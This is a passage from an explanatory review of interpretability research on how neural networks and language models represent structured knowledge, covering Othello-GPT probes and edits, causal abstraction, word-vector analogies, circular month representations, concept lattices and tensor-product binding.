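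This accuracy is not conclusive, because the same probe also reached 99% on artificial activations in which every pair of square and state had its own random vector. The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. For Othello-GPT, the row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the artificial activations and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen colours. Some of the order therefore comes from the probe and from typical Othello positions, but a good part seems to come from the network. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores squares and colours separately.

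### Changing the board

Causal interventions can test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues picked one disc in a position and adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. Measured against the altered board, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position, and the predictions after the edit averaged 0.12.

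Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single vector at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

where d is the linear probe's direction for the new state of the square and α sets the strength of the edit. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. Lee and colleagues found that such edits add up. Errors stayed close to zero when they changed several squares at once, although they searched for the best strength of each edit in every case, which flatters the result somewhat. This is close to a direct demonstration of structured knowledge.

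Li and colleagues also made 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game can reach. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could contain these boards, so the network cannot have stored the right moves for them. Each square is in a familiar state and only the combination is new, so this counts as recombination, even though the researchers created the combination inside the network instead of giving it as input.

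A positive result of this kind shows that the representation influences the output, but not that it is the only influence. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the correct board. The network presumably has some other way to find legal moves when few empty squares remain. But it still used the board late in the game, since edits to late positions left only 0.112 errors on average.

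A negative result is harder to interpret, because the network might not use the information or might have a second copy of it. Li and colleagues had to edit several layers in succession, because the later layers also draw on information from before the edit and partly undo the change. A researcher who edited only one layer might have concluded that Othello-GPT doesn't use its information about the board.

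### Patching and causal abstraction

Adding a vector can produce activations that no real input would. Patching reduces this risk by taking the new values from another run of the same network. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of its activations, and inserts them while the network processes a second input. If the answer changes as we would expect from the first input, those activations carry the relevant information. The combination may still be unnatural, but each part is something the network produces.

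Patching needs well-matched pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues built such pairs by taking 4,569 partial games that included a given move, such as A4, and replacing that move with another. They compared how strongly each attention head in the first layer signalled that A4 was empty. This shows where the information enters the network. Patching a head's output from one game into the other would also test whether the predicted moves depend on that output.

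Causal abstraction extends the idea from single pieces of information to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes down the steps that the network might be carrying out, matches each intermediate result to some of the activations, and checks whether every patch has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different". The natural algorithm has three steps:

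left = (does the first object match the second?)

right = (does the third object match the fourth?)

answer = (does left equal right?)

A version of their example is small enough to work through. Let the inputs x₁ to x₄ each be 0 or 1, and let a network have four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

With a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, the network answers "yes" if |a − b| − 0.99(a + b) is zero or less. Nothing in these formulas is labelled "left" or "right". The hypothesis is that h₃ and h₄ together represent "right", and that the pair counts as "same" when h₃ = h₄.

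For the input 1, 0, 1, 1 we get a = 1 and b = 0. The result is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "no", which is correct. For the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the last two units are h₃ = 1 and h₄ = 0. Patching these two values into the first run makes b = 1, and the result becomes 0 − 1.98 = −1.98, so the answer changes to "yes". The algorithm predicts the same change, because left is "different" and right is now "different" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such patches on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

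Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that in one network that had learned a version of this task, no groups of neurons corresponded to the two comparisons. They found the correspondence only after rotating the activations, so that each new axis was a mixture of neurons. Researchers train the rotation much as they would train a probe. The function that translates between activations and the algorithm's variables is called the alignment map. High accuracy on new patches is evidence that the network works as the algorithm describes. Low accuracy might mean that the algorithm is wrong, or only that the map was too simple to capture the correspondence.

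### When any algorithm fits

A more flexible alignment map might find structure that a rotation misses, but Sutter and colleagues proved that if the maps can be arbitrarily complex, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. A perfect match would then not show which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes that the network is large enough, that no layer loses information about the input, and that each layer can lead to every possible output, which is idealised but not unreasonable.

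The map can act as a lookup table. If every input produces its own pattern of activations, the map can use the pattern to identify the input and then look up what the algorithm's variables should be. After a patch, it can output whichever activations will make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out the whole algorithm itself, just as an overly powerful probe can compute the Othello board itself. Changing activations, rather than only reading them, therefore does not remove this problem.

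Sutter and colleagues showed that this problem also arises in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and a language model has to supply the name Juana. The proposed algorithm first works out which of the two people is the giver and then names the other. With flexible maps, this algorithm matched models from the Pythia family perfectly even when their weights were still random. Two of the smaller models could not do the task even after training. A perfect match under such a map therefore cannot show that a model implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and unrestricted maps the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that a network stores in a more complex form, but with unrestricted maps researchers can match a network to any algorithm.

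One reply is to keep the maps simple. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses maps that pick out only a few directions in the activations (low-rank orthogonal matrices). *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can magnify a vector. In Sutter's experiments, a linear map came close to a perfect match only with the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own success at the task. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did, so they are not completely reliable either. They also miss some real structure. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. They knew of no such case in a large pretrained language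 model, which is somewhat reassuring, although most searches have used linear tools.

The other reply is to require the match to hold for new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low, as it would be for a lookup table. Geiger and colleagues argue that this is the right standard because we almost always want to explain more than the behaviour we have already observed. If certain activations represent "same" for shapes, they should also represent it for arrows. A match that fails this test might still count as an implementation in a weak sense, since it lets a researcher control the network, but it would explain very little.

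The second reply seems stronger. It doesn't require knowing in advance how networks store information, and it judges the researcher's interpretation, like the network, by its success on combinations kept out of training. It also has the same weakness as other held-out tests. The flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so a slightly less strict test would not have revealed the problem.

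### Replacing the parts

A still more demanding test is to replace part of the network with the proposed description. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, did this with decision trees. Each tree predicts one neuron's activation from the answers to up to four questions about the board, such as whether C4 is empty. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

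When Singh and colleagues replaced well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values. The second result is needed because if the network had performed just as well without the neurons, its accuracy with the trees would not have been evidence that the trees were right.

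They also silenced neurons whose trees included one way of making a move legal, such as trapping discs along a certain diagonal. For squares outside the central area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different line did. The effect was selective, but in most positions the network still gave the move a fair probability, so the trees had not captured everything that led the network to predict the move.

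A successful replacement shows that a description supplies what the rest of the network needs, at least on the inputs tested. The untouched neurons may be compensating for the description's errors, but they can do less of this when a researcher replaces more of the network. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* goes far beyond single neurons and replaces the entire process that produces a network's representations with one tensor product equation. A failed replacement is evidence against that particular description, but the network may still have another kind of structure. For example, a decision tree limited to four questions cannot express a rule with five conditions.

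Replacement could also become trivial if the description were allowed to be as long as one liked. A tree with a separate branch for every Othello position could imitate any neuron. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a standard that takes length into account. An explanation should divide the network into parts that people can describe one at a time, and the parts must combine to give the behaviour of the whole. Each description must also be detailed enough to reconstruct its part to within a chosen margin of error. Among the explanations that pass, the best is the shortest, where

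total length = length of the parts and their connections + length of their interpretation

A lookup table should do badly by this standard because it needs an entry for every input. Gauderis and colleagues see their proposal as a way to find candidate algorithms, which causal abstraction could then test. The proposal is so far a mathematical framework, and its second term is hard to measure because the amount of explanation a part needs depends on which concepts the reader already has.

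| Method | Question it answers | Main way to be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Can a readout recover this information from the activations? | The probe works out the answer itself |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which directions recur in the activations? | The list of features is incomplete, or hides how they combine |
| Editing and patching | Does changing these activations change the output as predicted? | A second route in the network masks the effect |
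| Causal abstraction | Do the network's internal states interact as this algorithm predicts? | A flexible alignment map does the algorithm's work |
| Replacement | Is this description enough to preserve the behaviour? | The untouched parts make up for its errors |

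## How are concepts arranged inside a network?

Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc in Othello-GPT by adding a single vector to its activations. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like this. As the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises it, language models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations. The state for one input is then a weighted sum:

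x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction for one concept, and each s is the strength of that concept on this input. The colour-and-shape code is a simple case, with one direction for green and another for triangle. (A plain sum ignores order, so a sentence needs something more, such as Smolensky's bindings.)

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, restates a stricter definition that comes from Park and colleagues. A direction d represents an attribute such as "plural" if moving along it makes that attribute more likely and leaves unrelated attributes alone:

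P(plural | x + αd) > P(plural | x)

P(past tense | x + αd) = P(past tense | x)

This must hold for every state x and every positive α. Attributes are "unrelated" if they can vary independently, as number and tense can. A network that met this definition exactly would have structured knowledge of both.

The meaning of the angles between directions is less clear. A language model scores each candidate next word by the dot product of its final state and that word's output vector. If we doubled the first entry of every state and halved the first entry of every output vector, all the scores would stay the same. But the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, would become (2, 1) and (2, −1) and would no longer be at right angles. Park and colleagues therefore choose a way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, that puts unrelated concepts at right angles. *The Linear Representation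 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

### Arithmetic with words

The idea became famous through word vectors, which simple networks learned by predicting nearby words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that each relationship between words had its own characteristic offset. With invented numbers, let

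man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 2), king = (6, 1), queen = (6, 2)

king − man + woman = (6, 2) = queen

The same arithmetic gave the green triangle from three other pictures. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports another well-known case, in which the result of Madrid − Spain + France was closer to Paris than to any other word.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built a test of 19,544 such questions. One of their new designs, the skip-gram model, got 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar exactly right. Guessing from a vocabulary of 82,000 words would have scored close to zero. They excluded the words in the question when they searched for the word nearest to the result.

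That rule can produce the answer "queen" even when the two pairs of words don't share an offset. Suppose queen were at (6, 4). The offset from king to queen would then be three times the offset from man to woman. The sum would still be (6, 2), and the nearest word would be king. But the rule excludes king, man and woman, so the answer would still be "queen".

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that without the rule, the nearest word was the starting word ("king" in this example) in 93% of cases. For plurals, picking the starting word's nearest neighbour scored 70%, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still scored 45%. Reversing the questions about common capitals cut accuracy from 90% to 53%, although the offset was the same apart from its sign. But across all categories, the offset method scored about 60% and the nearest neighbour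 about 24%, so the offsets contributed something.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, showed that the method worked best when the answer was close to the starting word. They also cite earlier work in which a trained method recovered relations that the offsets had missed, so word vectors can contain a relation even when the analogy fails. The scoring rule also affected claims about prejudice, because it excludes "doctor" as an answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, argue that the way researchers used analogies exaggerated some biases and perhaps hid others, although word vectors do contain human biases.

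Only part of the 2013 result has held up. Some relations have roughly consistent offsets, which is a much weaker finding than the neat parallelograms that made the result famous.

### Circles, curves and maps

Some concepts do not fit along a single direction. Months form a cycle, so arranging them on a straight line would separate two neighbours, such as December and January. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that need more than one dimension, and found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports causal evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for addition with weekdays and months, such as finding the month five months after November, which is addition modulo 12.

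Representations of historical years lie on an open, rippled curve. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of events, from a language model's activations.

In a study of Llama 3.1 8B, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circular arrangement of weekdays. Its prompts include sentences with varying degrees of certainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". These are a good test because positions between two days should be meaningful if the ring represents more than seven separate points. *Arithmetic in the Wild* argues that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition, so a circle in the activations need not be the whole mechanism.

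### From symmetry to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur together. Their proofs concern simple word-vector models, which learn from nothing else. Given enough dimensions, such a model arranges its vectors so that

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ

where Mᵢⱼ is positive if words i and j occur near each other more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. For months, this score depends almost entirely on the gap between them. January and March get about the same score as March and May. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

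Four seasons are enough to see what follows. Say the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. These vectors have the required dot products:

spring = (1, 0), summer = (0, 1), autumn = (−1, 0), winter = (0, −1)

They are four evenly spaced points on a circle, and any other solution is the same figure rotated or reflected.

The argument for twelve months is similar. Move every month on by one, so that January takes February's place and December takes January's. The gaps stay the same, so the dot products do too, and the move must therefore be a rigid rotation or reflection of the whole set of vectors. Twelve such moves bring every month back to where it began. The months therefore lie on a circle, or on several circles in separate planes. For month number t, the coordinates are

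a₁ cos(30°t), a₁ sin(30°t), a₂ cos(60°t), a₂ sin(60°t), …

These are the same kind of waves that the modular addition network used. The radii a₁, a₂ and so on depend on how the scores change with the gap. Karkada and colleagues found that the scores decline roughly exponentially, which gives

aₙ ∝ 1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ sets how slowly they decline. If σ corresponds to half a year, the second circle has about half the radius of the first and the third about a third. A plot of the two largest dimensions therefore shows a single circle, and the smaller ones appear as ripples.

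Years do not form a cycle, so the waves that represent them need not complete whole cycles, and the curve stays open. Representing places requires waves in two dimensions. A few slow waves added together approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can recover latitude even if no single dimension encodes it. The predicted shapes closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

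When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrence scores between months from a table covering 25,000 words, vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the right order round a circle. The researchers left out May, presumably because "may" is also a verb. The months can get their positions from other seasonal words, such as "ski", which occurs more often with "December" than with "August". A handful of these words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

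*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. For example, transposition and inversion turn major and minor chords into one another. If these operations leave the statistics of chords unchanged, the theory predicts that the learned vectors will contain the circle of fifths from music theory.

### Does the origin of the shape matter?

The circle of months may simply be a fact about text, which any good compression of the text would reproduce. Word vectors contain the circle but do not calculate anything with it, so finding a circle in a model does not by itself show that the model can reason about dates.

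But a structure's origin doesn't settle what it does. The waves in the modular addition network came from training on sums, and they are still part of how the network adds. The circle of months counts as structured knowledge if later processing uses a month's position on it in the same way for every month, and the causal evidence from Mistral and Llama suggests that this happens at least sometimes. The statistical patterns in the text also reflect patterns in the world. For example, people write about skiing in December because of the season.

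Karkada and colleagues' theory does not yet explain why a large language model's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Simple word vectors can't adapt to context in this way. The theory also doesn't explain the geometry of hierarchies, such as the one that puts eagles under birds and birds under animals.

### Concepts as regions

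Xiong's lattice hypothesis is about these hierarchies. Each attribute gets a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if

v · d ≥ τ

This cuts the space in two, and each side is called a half-space. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. For example, let the first number in each vector measure flying and the second hunting, with a threshold of 0.5 for both:

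eagle = (0.9, 0.8), sparrow = (0.8, 0.1), wolf = (0.1, 0.9)

"Flies" includes the eagle and the sparrow, while "flies and hunts" includes only the eagle, so "and" corresponds to the overlap of two regions. "Or" has only a looser counterpart, because the union of two regions is not usually an overlap of half-spaces. Xiong instead uses the smallest concept that covers both regions. For dogs and wolves, that might be canines, which would also include foxes.

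Together, these concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a broadest concept below both and a narrowest concept above both. Xiong proves that this structure exists, but any table of which objects have which attributes yields a lattice, even one filled in at random, so the proof is little evidence about language models in particular. The more important question is whether simple cuts can recover a sensible table from a model's activations.

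Xiong tested this on five groups of concepts from WordNet, a dictionary organised as a hierarchy, with attributes that GPT-4o had labelled. For animals in Gemma-7B, the cuts scored 83.2% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, compared with 45.3% for random directions. Scores were lower for abstract concepts, at 71.4% for events and 75.4% for cognition. Predicting which concepts fall under which others was harder. The best score was 77.1%, for animals in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 66.7% for a simpler method based on average vectors. For plants in Mistral-7B, the simpler method scored higher, at 60.5% compared with 57.1%.

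The evidence for "and" and "or" is weaker still. The top results for "horse and zebra" were "horse", "pony", "stallion", "mare" and "foal", although nothing is both a horse and a zebra. The scoring formula may be part of the reason. For "and", it takes the lower of the two concepts' values on each attribute, which keeps only what they share, whereas the overlap of two regions should have the attributes of both. Xiong also did not intervene on the models, so the results show that a reader can extract attributes with simple cuts, but not that the models reason with them.

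### A subspace that the model uses

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses its arrangement of concepts in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B examples of descriptions paired with words, then a new description to match with a word, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for "moon". The model got 74.56% of the words right with one example and 87.95% with 24.

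They then searched the middle and late layers for directions along which the model's states for different concepts varied in a consistent way. The space that these directions span is what they call the conceptual subspace. To find out what it contributes, they corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the component of the original state that lay in the subspace:

x′ = x_corrupted + P(x_original − x_corrupted)

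Here P keeps only the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace. The measure is how much of the right word's lost log-probability was recovered.

| Corrupted part of the prompt | Loss recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|
| descriptions in the examples | 91% |
| words in the examples | 88% |
| the new description | 98% |

Random subspaces of the same size recovered far less than the conceptual subspace. Keeping only the conceptual subspace left performance almost unchanged in most layers. Removing it at the most sensitive layers cut the probability of the right word by more than half, but the model did not fail completely, so it must have other ways to reach the answer.

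Xu and colleagues ran a causal test that resembles the arithmetic with words. They took the difference between a model's states for two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit a second set using a rotation learned from other concepts, and added it to the second concept's state there. The model's preference shifted towards the first concept almost as strongly as when the patch came from the same context. A rule about discarding words can't inflate this result, though the score compares the probabilities of only the two words involved. The effects were clearest in larger models. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in controlled tasks, where a compact subspace carried much of the information whose causal effect patching could recover.

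The vectors discussed so far stand for objects or their attributes. A function vector represents an operation, such as giving the opposite of a word. Eric Todd and colleagues made such vectors by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrated the same task. Adding the vector for "opposite" to a prompt with no examples could make the model give the opposite of the word in the prompt. Because the same vector works for many words, adding it is closer to what Shea calls a non-content-specific step than adding a direction for "plural" is.

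### Are separate directions enough?

A network may represent concepts separately at one layer and still fail to recombine them. Liang, Qian and colleagues showed this in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), using networks trained to draw a blurred spot at position (x, y), with x and y supplied as separate inputs. The training positions formed a square ring, so every x and every y occurred in training, but the combinations in the central hole did not.

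When the target lay well inside the hole, the networks superimposed memorized images, drawing several spots at positions from the ring that shared the target's x or y coordinate. Measurements of the layers showed that x and y were perfectly separate at the input but became mixed on the way to the output.

Two changes helped. The first gave every value of x and every value of y its own picture-sized map inside the network, with a penalty for complicated maps. The second added training pictures of stripes, a vertical one for each x and a horizontal one for each y. A network trained only on stripes drew crosses at unseen positions, and it then learned to draw just the intersection from a small number of spot pictures. Without stripes, the number of training pictures needed grew with the cube of the picture's width, so doubling the width required about eight times as many, compared with about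 twice as many when stripes were included.

Liang and colleagues conclude that a network must keep the parts separate in the space where it builds the output, as well as in an earlier abstract code. That fits their results well, but they used a toy task and did not test transformers. It isn't obvious what in a language model would correspond to the stripes.

Separate codes at the input do not prevent the memorization leak either, in which values stored for trained pairs distort the answers for new ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld derived a formula for its size in kernel models. Let S be the share of the representation that belongs to each part alone, which leaves 1 − 2S for the pair. If the task is again to add two hidden values, and these values average zero, the model's answer for an unseen pair is

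m × (v₁ + v₂), where m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

and p is the number of values that training combined with every possible partner. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so the model answers 3.3 instead of 5. With p = 5, m rises to 0.91 and the answer to 4.5. Only if the pair has no share at all (S = 0.5) is the answer exactly right. In trained image networks, the leak was worse when two digits stood closer together in the picture, which made the networks mix them more.

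Training data can also lead a network to learn the wrong rule. In another of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each input has two features that point to category 1 or 2, and a context that determines which feature counts. The hardest version withholds from training every case in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. Among the remaining cases, the answer is category 1 two times out of three when the first feature counts, and category 2 two times out of three when the second counts. A network can therefore do fairly well in training by predicting the category from the context and memorising the exceptions, but this gives the wrong answer in every withheld case. Convolutional networks and vision transformers all scored below chance on those cases. With fewer combinations withheld, the context was a poorer guide, and the same kinds of network scored above chance.

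## How does a network represent which part goes where?

Separate directions for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" can record which words a sentence contains, but not which animal does the chasing. To represent that, a network also has to bind each word to its place. Smolensky showed in theory how tensor products could do this, decades before large language models existed. Researchers now study how trained networks do it in two ways. Some look for a formula that describes the vectors a network produces, while others trace the components that bind a word to its place and later use that binding.

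### Swapping a network's vectors for a formula

McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky took the first approach in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their method, DISCOVER, replaces a network's vectors with ones calculated from tensor products, then checks whether the network still works.

Their running example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. An encoder compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. Everything the decoder needs, including the order of the letters, must therefore be in those 64 numbers. The method has four steps:

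1. The researchers choose fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles are a guess about how the network labels positions.
2. They write the vector for a whole list as W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b. Each f is the vector for a letter and each r the vector for its role, while W is a matrix and b a constant vector.
3. They adjust all of these numbers until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's.
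4. They give the formula's vectors for new lists to the original decoder, and count how often its entire output is correct.

The decoder gets no extra training, so it has to treat the formula's vectors as if they came from its own encoder.

W and b are needed because a network may arrange the same code in a way that looks like noise. Suppose that A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, and that the plain code for a pair of letters is just the two numbers. Let W turn every pair (x, y) into (x + y, x − y):

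| letters | plain code | after W |
|---|---|---|
| BA | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| CA | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| BB | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |
| CB | (3, 2) | (5, 1) |

The last column no longer looks like a list of letters, but changing the first letter from B to C still adds (1, 1), whatever the second letter is.

The formula could easily fail to fit. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, then the vectors must satisfy

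QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ

A network has no general obligation to obey such equations. When the formula does fit, that is informative.

McCoy and colleagues tried five sets of roles. For the list Q M Z C, they are:

| roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from the left | first | second | third | fourth |
| from the right | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| two-way | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
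| neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| no order | present | present | present | present |

With two-way positions, the decoder was correct at least 99.98% of the time for each of ten separately trained networks. Counting from the right worked nearly as well, but counting from the left worked badly, as one might expect when the output has to begin with the last letter.

The researchers then trained four kinds of network on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. The networks were a plain feedforward network, a recurrent one, a transformer, and a modified transformer whose decoder could read only one vector. Two-way positions gave an average accuracy above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task. The exception was the modified transformer on reversing, at 97.3%.

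The two-way roles did better than the neighbour roles in every case, even though there are only 21 of them and 729 neighbour roles. A larger set of roles gives the formula more numbers to adjust, but that doesn't by itself explain a better fit. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, so that their original order didn't matter, even the "no order" roles fitted fairly well. The networks seem to encode order mainly when the task requires it. Two-way roles include both one-way schemes, however, so their success doesn't show that a network encodes both directions.

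### Full stops and whole prompts

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, and no single vector has to represent the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector at the full stop might, because the full stop is the first token at which the whole sentence is available. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-2 XL.

First they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector. Its accuracy was 100% on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", typically above 85% on lists of three to five nouns, and typically above 50% on more complicated sentences, where a single wrong word counted as failure. Then they gave this decoder vectors from the formula. With subject, verb and object as roles, it again reconstructed every simple sentence. For lists, vectors built with two-way positions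 as roles worked about as well as the models' own vectors.

Two-way positions also worked better than grammatical roles on the complicated sentences, so the full stop's vector seems to encode word order more than grammar. The decoder was new, so its success shows that the models' vectors have this structure, but not that the models use it.

Experiments with GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fill that gap. The model did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for every token of the problem, in all 25 layers, with vectors from the formula, but left its vectors for the instructions unchanged. The model then wrote its answer as usual.

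The roles that worked best were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x", and treated each token's vector as describing the earlier tokens as well as its own. With these roles, average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own, and the largest loss was in arithmetic. Roles that limited each vector to its own token did worse on every task, so a token's vector evidently carries some information about the tokens before it.

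### Moving an adjective

If the vectors really are sums of bindings, researchers should be able to take one binding out and put another in. Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To move the adjective, McCoy and colleagues changed the vectors as follows:

new = old − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

They made the corresponding change at every later token that should carry a trace of "polite". GPT-OSS then answered as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the present-tense task, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time and moving a relative clause worked 95.8% of the time. In some cases the model also had to change a verb from singular to plural to agree with its new subject.

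Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 attempts at each, the mean success rate was 90.3%. Some edits replaced a filler but kept its role the same. For instance, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

An edit to a role might only be changing a word's position in the line. To check this, the researchers compared pairs of edits like these:

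- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth, but the grammatical change is different. If only position mattered, the vector that makes one change should also make the other. For these sentences, only the right vector worked, and it worked every time. The results were less clear-cut when the sentences contained relative clauses. In the worst case, the wrong vectors worked 39% and 61% of the time, so some of these edits probably rely on word order.

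### Leaving pairs out of the fit

The network could still be storing a list of pairs, with one vector for "polite as object adjective" and an unrelated one for "polite as subject adjective", much like the old units for "John-subject" and "John-object". A sufficiently large formula could fit those vectors too, and adding or subtracting them would still edit the sentence.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some filler-role pairs when fitting the formula. In the letter tasks, for example, the fitting data never had A in first place or C in third, although both letters appeared in other positions. The formula had to build the vector for "A in first place" from what it had learned about A and first place separately. The result would be wrong if the network's own vector for that pair was unrelated to its vectors for other pairs.

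They compared the results with a generous baseline. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and that the pairs for A, C and D are new to the formula. A decoder might still place M, Q and W correctly and work out which three letters are left. It would then have to guess how to put three letters in three gaps, which it can do in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. With n new pairs, the chance of success is

1/n!

Chance accuracy is one half for two pairs, one sixth for three and about 4% for four. Accuracy well above chance means that the parts of a pair predict the whole.

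A control experiment shows why the test is needed. The researchers built one artificial encoder from tensor products and another that gave every pair of letter and position its own random vector. Decoders trained on either could copy lists almost perfectly. The formula fitted both encoders when no pairs were withheld, but once there were new pairs it worked only for the first. (Lee and colleagues' Othello probe could likewise fit a random vector for each pair.)

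The formula passed this test for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and letter task, for all seven language models except in some of their earliest layers, and for all of GPT-OSS's six tasks except arithmetic. With enough dimensions, the formula can turn into a list of pairs, so the researchers added a penalty that encourages it to leave dimensions unused. In the three language models on which they tuned the penalty, it raised accuracy with five new pairs from zero to between 86% and 90%. This dependence on the penalty is a little uncomfortable, but a penalty on the formula can't make the network's own vectors regular.

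The network had already been trained on these pairs, though, even if they were new to the formula. The test therefore shows that a network's codes for familiar combinations are systematic, but not that the network can handle unfamiliar ones, and often it can't. For instance, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often make mistakes when it is an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce a systematic code only for the pairs that occur in the data. Word vectors show how this could happen. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the position that the analogy with "king" requires.

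### What a good fit leaves open

The researcher has to supply the roles. For GPT-OSS, that meant writing a separate scheme for every type of task, which required already knowing how the task was structured. A short conventional program could also do each of these tasks perfectly. Ordinary conversation depends on much looser associations, and nobody has fitted the formula to it.

The fit also describes the vectors without explaining how the network computes them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a network multiplies fillers by roles. Several other mathematical schemes for binding are special cases of their formula, so a good fit doesn't show which one a network uses.

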